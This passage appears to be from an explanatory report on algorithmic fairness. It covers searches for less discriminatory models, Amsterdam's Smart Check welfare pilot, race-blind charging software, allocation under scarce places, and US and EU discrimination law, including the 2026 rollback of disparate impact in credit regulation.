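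The check on new cases is essential because, as Laufer and colleagues point out, a rule can memorise past applicants, giving it perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another, and still be useless for anyone else. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This is a poor excuse for not searching, because a company with full information about its applicants could still get very close.

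A company also needs to know when to stop retraining its model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. It estimates the most that another round of training is likely to achieve, so a developer can stop when the gain is no longer worth the cost. In their tests, after about 60 models, and sometimes fewer than 10, each extra model reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. But they trained each model on samples from only 3,000 records. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands, so their retrained models probably vary less by chance.

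Lenders' own searches are often much narrower. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in American finance. Most of those who described a search said they removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the original. Many said their firms would accept almost no loss of performance. One had heard modellers call a change of 0.000001 in AUC meaningful, though it is far too small for any realistic test to detect. Another complained that firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but won't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

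Even a thorough search compares models built from the same records to predict the same target, so it can't correct a bad target or fill in a thin credit file.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigating. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over this screening. It was supposed to send fewer people to investigators and find more errors.

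Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the safeguards for a model that scored welfare applicants. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. Its design let people see how each fact affected the score. The city's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. A council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, then asked it to abandon the model because it considered scoring every applicant disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

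Amsterdam wanted the same share of each group to face a needless investigation. This differs from an equal false positive rate, which is calculated only among people whose applications did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives both measures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
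|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, the model's flags were more often right for the group with the higher false positive rate. By the city's chosen measure, it was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, and it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones.

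The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Suppose past investigations found problems in 40 of 100 Western applicants' files and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants' files. The developers could count each Western file with a problem as 1.25 files and each non-Western one as 0.83, then swap those weights for files without problems. Both groups would then have a problem rate of 50%, and the model would learn less from facts that mainly indicate nationality.

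In tests on past applications, reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But Lighthouse Reports found that it also made the groups differ more in how often a flag was wrong, and made the model less fair to full-time parents.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than the city had hoped, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

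The pilot flagged too many people, probably because the threshold was too low. More than half of the training files had problems, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed, but chance may have played a part. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged a tenth of them altogether, a 22% difference would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

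The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023. The official later said that an algorithm with such a bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The live test uncovered faults that the earlier checks and approvals had missed, which is a strong argument for running one. But stopping the pilot may not have made the system fairer. The city returned to its caseworkers, who had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants in its own earlier analysis. Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had replaced them, which made a comparison impossible. The city could have settled whether the model was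 fairer than the caseworkers by randomly assigning applications to one or the other and having the same investigators check a sample from each.

### Race-blind charging

Testing can also show that a rule doesn't achieve its purpose, even when the software follows it correctly. In 2022 California passed a law requiring prosecutors to make a first charging decision from police reports with explicit mentions of race, names and skin colour removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a program they had developed to remove these details. At least half of the state's 58 county prosecutors' offices use it, and it processed at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

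The program uses a language model to find the narrative in each report and replace the forbidden details with neutral labels. It has to remove "Will" when it is a name but keep it when it is a verb. The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states and tested the program on 1,067 of the longer ones. It removed everything the law requires from 96.7% of them, a strict standard because one missed name in a long report counts as a failure. The researchers had cut the failure rate by nearly 80% by correcting errors they found during testing.

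They then tried to predict the arrested person's race from the edited reports. When they removed only what the law requires, they could still do so to some extent, because addresses, neighbourhoods and hairstyles also carry information about race. The program removes these details too, which eliminated 43.1% of the remaining predictive signal. A prosecutor's office could therefore comply with the law and still leave clues to race in its files.

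These results concern what prosecutors can read and don't show whether race-blind review changes whom they charge. Studies also disagree about how much racial bias there was in charging decisions to begin with. Even perfect masking could not remove bias that enters earlier, for example when police decide whom to arrest.

### Collecting better data

Smart Check's developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from people officials had already found suspicious. Investigating a random sample of applications would have shown how common errors were in each group and which errors caseworkers overlooked. The IRS's random audits do this for tax returns, and a lender can learn something similar by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse.

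Random checks find few cases when the outcome is rare. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, investigating 1,000 at random will find about 30 frauds and put about 970 other people through an investigation. An agency can reduce this burden by using a lighter check for the sample, or by sampling more heavily where its model's predictions are least certain and adjusting for the uneven sampling in the analysis.

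More records help when a group is small. If 20 of 100 people in a group have an outcome, the margin of error on the 20% estimate is about 8 percentage points. With 400 people, it falls to about 4 points. More records might have helped in Kansas, where Rodolfa and colleagues probably had too few Hispanic people to choose a model reliably.

Adding more people to the data helps much less when a group's records are uninformative, as Blattner and Nelson found when they gave minority borrowers more weight in training. Such a group needs new facts about each person, such as the second blood marker doctors added to kidney tests. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that, at a minimum, companies should collect extra information that reduces a disparity when the gain in accuracy covers the cost of collecting it. In the invented example of thin files, better information prevented 60 defaults, so the lender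 could spend as much on that information as the defaults would have cost and be no worse off.

An agency also needs to know or estimate people's race before it can check for racial disparities. Many lenders infer race from surnames and addresses, but a poor method can hide a real disparity, as happened when a credit-scoring company used postcodes alone.

### A milder response to a flag

An agency can also keep its model and change what happens to the people it flags, as Mayson recommends. A court can send defendants reminders or pay for their rides, and a welfare office could phone an applicant about a missing document before opening an investigation. Errors might still affect some groups more than others, but each would do much less harm.

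A check that costs an agency little can still be hard on the person being checked, as the IRS's audits by mail are. The burden is light only if the person keeps their money during the check and the agency doesn't treat an unanswered letter as an admission.

The law may limit how lenient an agency can be. Amsterdam's spokesperson said national rules oblige the city to punish welfare recipients for mistakes. A reminder also can't replace detention when a judge is worried about violence. But where the aim is to help people, an agency can look for those who are missing out. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

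### More places or better predictions?

When an algorithm flags people for help, an agency can spend money on improving its predictions or on helping more people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares the benefits of these two options.

Suppose a school district has 200 tutoring places, and half go to students who would otherwise drop out. A better model would raise that share to 60%, reaching 20 more of these students. The district could instead add 100 places. The next students on the list have a slightly lower risk, so perhaps 45 of the 100 would otherwise drop out. That is 2.25 times as many as the better model would add, so the extra places are the better purchase unless they cost more than 2.25 times as much as the model.

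In one of Perdomo's mathematical models, expanding a very small programme can bring more benefit than improving its predictions, however accurate they already are. A plausible reason is that when places are scarce, many people just below the cut-off need help nearly as much as those above it. The comparison assumes that the agency knows its costs and that the programme helps people. It doesn't support building more jail cells, because adding places to a harmful intervention can spread the harm.

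Evidence from real programmes is mixed on how much individual predictions help. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites a study of Wisconsin schools in which early-warning systems could deliver much of their value without predicting each student's risk. It also cites a study of eviction prevention in which choosing individual households worked substantially better than choosing neighbourhoods. An agency therefore has to compare the two approaches using its own data.

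### Ranking people when places are scarce

Adding places can also narrow the relative gap between groups. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, study two groups whose risks follow bell curves with the same spread but different averages. An agency helps everyone whose score is above a threshold. Let D be the first group's chance of getting help divided by the second's. When places are very scarce, D grows roughly in proportion to

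exp(t × ρ × Δ)

where t is the threshold, ρ measures how closely the score follows true risk, and Δ is the difference between the groups' average risks. Fewer places raise t and a more accurate score raises ρ, so each makes the effect of the other larger.

When two equally large groups have averages half a standard deviation apart and there are places for half of everyone, a perfectly accurate score selects about 60% of the higher-average group and 40% of the other, a ratio of 1.5. If there are places for only 1%, it selects about 1.6% and 0.4%, a ratio of nearly 4. With a much noisier score (ρ = 0.5), the ratio at 1% is only about 2, because more people from the lower-average group get a place through random error.

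The researchers tested this on risk scores for 583 families in Toronto's child welfare system and about 135,000 American breast cancer patients. They added random noise to the scores and simulated different numbers of places. Relative gaps grew as places became scarcer and as the noise decreased. The simulations confirm that the arithmetic holds for real scores, but they aren't evidence that a more accurate model has harmed anyone.

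A larger gap may even be desirable. In the cancer data, Black patients' average predicted risk of dying within five years was 42%, compared with 33% for white patients, so accurate ranking would give Black patients a larger share of the places. If the predictions are right, adding noise would take help away from people in greater danger. Moon and colleagues accept that their model doesn't show whether a given disparity is good or bad. The trap is most worrying when the target is wrong. For instance, a better prediction of medical costs can exclude underserved patients more consistently than a poor one.

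*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways to allocate places. Under strict ranking, the most urgent category gets everything it needs before the next gets anything. Under weighting, each category gets a fixed share of the places. In an invented example, two groups have 250 people each, with 70 urgent cases in the first group and 30 in the second. All the other cases are moderate. The weighted plan reserves half the places for urgent cases and half for moderate ones.

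| | Ranked, 300 places | Ranked, 50 places | Weighted, 50 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group helped | 64% | 14% | 11.5% |
| Second group helped | 56% | 6% | 8.5% |
| Urgent cases helped | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

Under ranking, cutting the places from 300 to 50 leaves the gap at 8 percentage points, but the first group goes from being 1.1 times as likely as the second to get a place to 2.3 times as likely. If the second group had no urgent cases, it would get no places. Moon and Guha prove that this ratio can grow without limit under ranking as the number of places shrinks. Weighting keeps the groups' chances closer, but in this example it leaves 25 additional urgent cases without help. Of the changes here, only adding places brings the groups' chances closer without turning away additional urgent cases.

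### Impact assessments, registers and appeals

Many governments ask agencies to assess an algorithm's risks before using it and to describe it in a public register. Amsterdam did both for Smart Check, but the pilot still failed. The Algorithm Register's entry on Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. As last updated in September 2025, the entry still describes the model as fairer and more effective than existing practice. It lists Smart Check as "out of use" but doesn't mention that the bias had reversed.

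The city achieved more through its wider openness. It gave journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on data it could not legally release. The journalists confirmed the original bias and found the problem for parents, which the city had not looked for. Publishing error rates by group, before and after launch, would let outsiders do some of this checking without a special arrangement.

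An assessment can stop a project if officials are willing to act on it. Another register entry, *reexamining benefit recipients*, describes how a Dutch municipality checked whether its model's inputs, such as language skills, could indirectly reveal nationality or origin. It could not rule out discrimination and stopped developing an improved version of the model.

Explanations and appeals work on individual cases. Smart Check was designed so that it could show which facts had raised an applicant's score. That might help the applicant correct a wrong record, but it would not show that the model wrongly flagged women more often. An appeal can reverse a bad decision, but only for people who know they can appeal and can make a case, and the IRS's experience with unanswered letters suggests that many won't do so. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical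 right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI, but an appeal could still correct errors for people who remain distrustful.

Outside pressure has a clearer record of changing what institutions do. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, a court in The Hague ended SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, in February 2020. Staff at American lenders told Black, Bogen and colleagues that regular examinations by regulators drove their fairness work more than the threat of lawsuits did. One said their firm would not even review its models without the legal risk. But some firms limited their fairness tests to race and sex because examiners seemed satisfied with that. The interviews don't measure how much the examinations reduced disparities among borrowers.

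## What does the law require and forbid?

US discrimination law has two main rules, which can conflict for a developer. One discourages using race at all, even to correct a model, and the other penalises unequal effects that the model's user can't justify. Since July 2026, the federal regulation on equal credit has kept only the first. This changed what examiners look for, which matters because staff at American lenders said that regulators' examinations drove most of their fairness testing. Housing law and several states keep both rules, while European law relies more on testing, human review and explanation.

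### Two rules that can conflict

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A lender that adds points to every white applicant's score is engaging in it, and a lender that feeds race into a model to make its predictions more accurate for Black applicants probably is too. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but it has no such exception for race.

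A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent to discriminate. The theory comes from Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and two tests for its better jobs. The requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance.

A claim usually has three steps. The challenger shows that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, and the lender then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The challenger can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve that need about as well. A lender might have two equally accurate models, one with a 40-point gap in approvals between men and women and the other with a 10-point gap. If it used the model with the larger gap, it would do well at the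 second step, because the model predicts repayment, but badly at the third. If nobody could build a comparable model with a smaller gap, the lender should win.

The conflict appears when the lender tries to reduce the gap. Setting a lower threshold for Black applicants would be disparate treatment. Choosing between two race-blind models because one has a smaller racial gap is harder to classify, since race affects the choice of model but not any applicant's score.

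The closest guidance is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after seeing that no Black candidate had scored high enough to be promoted. The Supreme Court called this disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. A lender that compares models before using any of them looks more like an employer designing a test than like New Haven. However, Ricci was about employment, and the Supreme Court has not decided how its reasoning applies to algorithms.

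### What the Constitution forbids

Courts and tax agencies must also respect the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. If a government classifies people by race, judges apply strict scrutiny, which means the policy must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Unequal effects alone don't violate the Constitution. Yang and Dobbie (2020) explain in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* that the Supreme Court requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. In 1987 the Court rejected a challenge to Georgia's death penalty despite statistics showing large racial disparities. A Black taxpayer who sued over the IRS's audit rates would probably have to prove that the agency chose its target in order to burden Black people, and the research on audits contains no evidence of that.

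Most lawyers conclude that a public risk tool should leave race out, and every commonly used tool in criminal justice does. Yang and Dobbie think this defeats its own purpose. Race can affect a score directly, as an input, or through what they call a proxy effect, when other inputs stand in for it. Leaving out race removes only the direct effect. Leaving out every input correlated with race would remove both, but in their New York City data all the commonly used inputs were correlated with it, including the current charge and the criminal record.

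In an invented example, a court has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants. A past arrest raises the risk of missing court by 10 percentage points in both groups. Black defendants' risk is also 10 points higher than that of white defendants with the same record, perhaps because their jobs are less secure.

| | No past arrest | Past arrest |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants' true risk | 20% (800 people) | 30% (200 people) |
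| Black defendants' true risk | 30% (400 people) | 40% (600 people) |
| Race-blind model | 23% | 38% |
| "Colorblinding-inputs" | 25% | 35% |
| "Minorities-as-whites" | 20% | 30% |

The race-blind model adds 14 points for a past arrest instead of 10. The extra four points are the proxy effect. Most people with an arrest are Black, so the points for an arrest include part of the difference between the groups.

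The last two rows are Yang and Dobbie's remedies. The first trains the model with race included, so that the arrest gets only its own 10 points, and then scores everyone using the same average value for race. The second trains the model on white defendants alone and applies it to everyone. Both use race in training, but two people with the same record always get the same score. Compared with the usual algorithms, either method would have substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained in New York.

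In the example, Black defendants with a past arrest have a true risk of 40%, and both remedies understate it by more than the race-blind model does. Adding race to diabetes screening had the opposite effect. The remedies also do not correct arrest records that reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods.

The legal argument has also become harder to make. In 2020 Yang and Dobbie could cite university admissions as a recent case in which the use of race had survived strict scrutiny, but the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023. They can still reply that universities changed an applicant's chances according to the applicant's own race, which Yang and Dobbie's methods never do. That is a good reply, but a court might not accept it, and a state that adopted either method now would be taking a considerable legal risk.

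### A risk score at sentencing

The best-known American ruling on risk scores, State v. Loomis (2016), did not resolve the question of race. Prosecutors in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS risk assessment rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

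Loomis argued that the court violated his right to due process by using his COMPAS score at sentencing. He said he couldn't check how COMPAS weighed its inputs, because the company treated that as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described groups of people rather than him, and that it took account of his sex.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could at least check the answers about himself in the report, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate, which fits the Broward County data. But Loomis had not brought a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, so the court did not decide whether the clause allows a tool to use sex, let alone race.

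The court ruled that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that the score can't be the determining factor in the sentence. It also required reports to judges to carry written warnings, including one that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The ruling came two months after ProPublica's investigation.

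These protections are weak. A judge who reads that a score may be unfair to minorities doesn't learn how unfair it is, or in which direction to adjust it for a particular defendant. A judge who has seen a score of 8 out of 10 may also find it hard to say afterwards whether it affected the length of the sentence.

### Washington gives up disparate impact

The federal government began to retreat from disparate-impact enforcement on April 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, to review pending cases that relied on them, and to start removing them from the regulations for Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes. Those regulations had also covered the many state courts and hospitals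 that receive federal money.

A defendant can win by justifying the practice, so the order exaggerates when it describes the theory as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The order's more serious argument is that fear of lawsuits pushes businesses to balance their results by race, which would itself be discrimination.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, but an agency can change how it interprets one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did so in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on April 22 that took effect on July 21. The regulation had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test", but it now states that the Act provides no such test. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

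Its main argument is that the credit law lacks the kind of wording the Supreme Court relied on when it held that employment and housing law cover disparate impact. Employment law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers because of race, and housing law forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable". These phrases describe results, whereas the credit law forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other protected traits.

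Critics have several answers. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in Griggs, and that Congress had Griggs in mind. A 1976 Senate report told courts they could consider the effects of a lender's practices and cited the case as a guide. Two federal appeals courts have found that the credit law covers disparate impact, and two more have assumed that it does. The CFPB replies that a committee report isn't law and that none of those courts analysed the text closely.

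The critics' best evidence is the Fair Housing Act. Its section on mortgage lending also forbids lenders to "discriminate" without mentioning results, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The Bureau answers that this section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, and that the credit law contains nothing similar. This is a fair distinction, but the Bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it wrote the section. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so they will decide the question themselves. A Supreme Court that focuses on the text may well side with the Bureau, but the mortgage precedent makes that far from certain.

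The practical arguments rest on less evidence. The Bureau worries that lenders will consider race to avoid being sued, and that liability will discourage AI models that could expand credit. Opponents noted that it gave no examples of lenders considering race for this reason. Many lenders interviewed by Black, Bogen and colleagues would accept almost no loss of performance to reduce a disparity, which suggests they weren't balancing their lending by race. The GAO, Congress's auditor, notes that the Bureau expects lower compliance costs but lacks the data to estimate the savings.

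The new rule still forbids lenders from deliberately using neutral inputs as stand-ins for race. The bank that scored everyone by postcode to refuse Black applicants would still be breaking the law. But someone would have to prove that intent, and a developer who lets software pick the most predictive of several hundred inputs may have no intention about race.

Two other federal bodies moved in the same direction. In June 2026, an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel challenged the government's guidelines on disparate impact in employment (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The opinion doesn't amend the employment statute or end private and state claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). On August 7, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it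 would bring no more disparate-impact claims (Husch Blackwell, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, 2026). The commissioners voted 2–0, and the FTC also loosened some obligations in earlier settlements involving car dealers. It will still pursue intentional discrimination by lenders.

The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also criticizes inferring race from surnames and addresses, citing high error rates for minorities. These methods do make many mistakes about individuals, but they can still measure a gap between groups if researchers account for the errors, as Elzayn and colleagues did for tax audits.

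### Credit programmes for disadvantaged groups

Special-purpose credit programmes used to give lenders one clearly lawful way to take race into account. Lenders could offer loans to a group that would otherwise struggle to get credit, and they could define that group by race or sex. Such a programme could have reached creditworthy people with little credit history whom lenders would reject based on an ordinary credit score.

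The 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use other protected traits, such as age, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that lenders must have evidence that the trait would otherwise have kept each participant from getting the credit. NCLC expects the paperwork to end most of these programmes. The rule does not change the requirements for non-profit and government programmes. The NCUA (2026), which regulates credit unions, reports that on August 25 it and six other federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement encouraging lenders to set up such programmes.

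### Where disparate impact survives

Mortgage applicants can still sue for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision binds the agencies too. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but that would not remove the claim from the statute. The Act also covers home-equity and home-improvement loans. It doesn't cover car loans, credit cards or most personal loans, so for those a borrower has to rely on state law.

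NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws against discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may be illegal in the state, and Maryland amended its fair-housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects. A national lender that uses one model everywhere may therefore have to keep testing it for disparities, regardless of the Bureau's position.

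New Jersey's rule, in force since late 2025, applies disparate impact to lending as well as to housing and employment. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop it. Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, reported in September that the association's lawyers call it "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation". The executive order had already told the Attorney General to look for ways federal law might override such state rules, so the federal government may support the industry's challenge.

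Other lawsuits challenge the federal rule from the opposite side. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the Bureau in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule contradicts the statute, that the Bureau allowed only 32 days for comments and failed to answer them properly, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The suit did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second case in Massachusetts on October 29. That case challenges the rule's removal of the effects test, its limits on special-purpose programmes, and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

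In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI in important decisions such as lending, housing, healthcare and government services. As first written, it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, to assess their systems' effects, and to let people correct their data and appeal. Lawmakers have argued since it passed about how far to narrow it. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, before it had taken effect, so it mainly shows what a state might demand of companies.

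### Rules for agencies and hospitals

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or access to services. A programme that selects tax returns for audit with no examiner involved could plausibly qualify. But these are internal government instructions, and they don't limit how unequal the results may be.

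A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals and insurers that take federal money to discriminate through tools that support decisions about patients. From May 2025 it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify which tools use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This requirement would cover the old kidney formula, which used race. It could easily miss the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because race was not an input and the fault was in what the algorithm was built to predict.

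### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, puts extensive duties on others that it calls high-risk, and leaves most alone. The domains in which American courts and agencies use risk scores fall into different categories:

- Credit scoring of individuals is high-risk, except for detecting financial fraud.
- Systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits, or whose benefits to cut or reclaim, are high-risk. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have been one.
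- Police and others may not predict that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. If the prediction supports a human assessment based on facts about the person's involvement in crime, the ban doesn't apply, but a tool for assessing the risk of reoffending is then generally high-risk.
- Choosing tax returns to audit is not on the high-risk list. The Act's preamble adds that systems for tax authorities' administrative work should not count as law-enforcement systems.

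The treatment of tax is a notable gap, given how unequal American audits were. A Dutch official who used a model to reclaim a family's childcare benefit would have to meet the high-risk duties, but a colleague who used a similar model to check the family's tax return might not.

The ban on crime prediction has applied since February 2025. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers will then have to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works, and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and credit scorers will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. None of these duties sets a maximum gap between groups. Europe's nearest equivalent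 to disparate impact is in its older equality laws, which forbid a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

Data protection law already gives people some rights over their scores. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid the rules because it had not made the lending decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

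In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, the Court settled what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the company had used and how, in terms she could understand. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then balances the company's interest against the person's, a review Eric Loomis did not get for COMPAS's weights.

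### One tool under each law

Suppose an accurate model does not use race but refuses people from one ethnic group twice as often as people from another, even though nobody designed it to.

| Law | Result |
|---|---|
| US equal protection (courts, tax agencies) | Lawful without proof of a discriminatory purpose |
| Federal credit regulation since July 2026 (such as car loans) | Lawful, unless the lender chose inputs as stand-ins for race |
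| Fair Housing Act (mortgages) | Unlawful if the lender can't justify it, or if a comparable model would have a smaller gap |
| New Jersey's rule (all lending) | Much the same as for mortgages, if the rule survives |
| EU equality law | Lawful only if appropriate and necessary |
| EU AI Act from December 2027 (credit, benefits) | Lawful once the developer and user have met the duties on testing, documentation and oversight |
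| EU data protection law | The person can demand an explanation and usually a human review |

The model's accuracy helps its owner under all these laws, but only the housing, state and equality laws hold the owner responsible for the gap between groups. Explaining a refusal to an applicant does little to reveal that gap, because she can't tell from her own file that the model refuses people like her twice as often as others.

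Finding the gap requires data on race or ethnicity. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. American law requires mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race, but the credit regulation generally forbids lenders to ask about it for most other loans, so they infer it from names and addresses. Some lenders asked the Bureau to confirm in the 2026 rule that they may keep doing this to check their own models. The Bureau declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.
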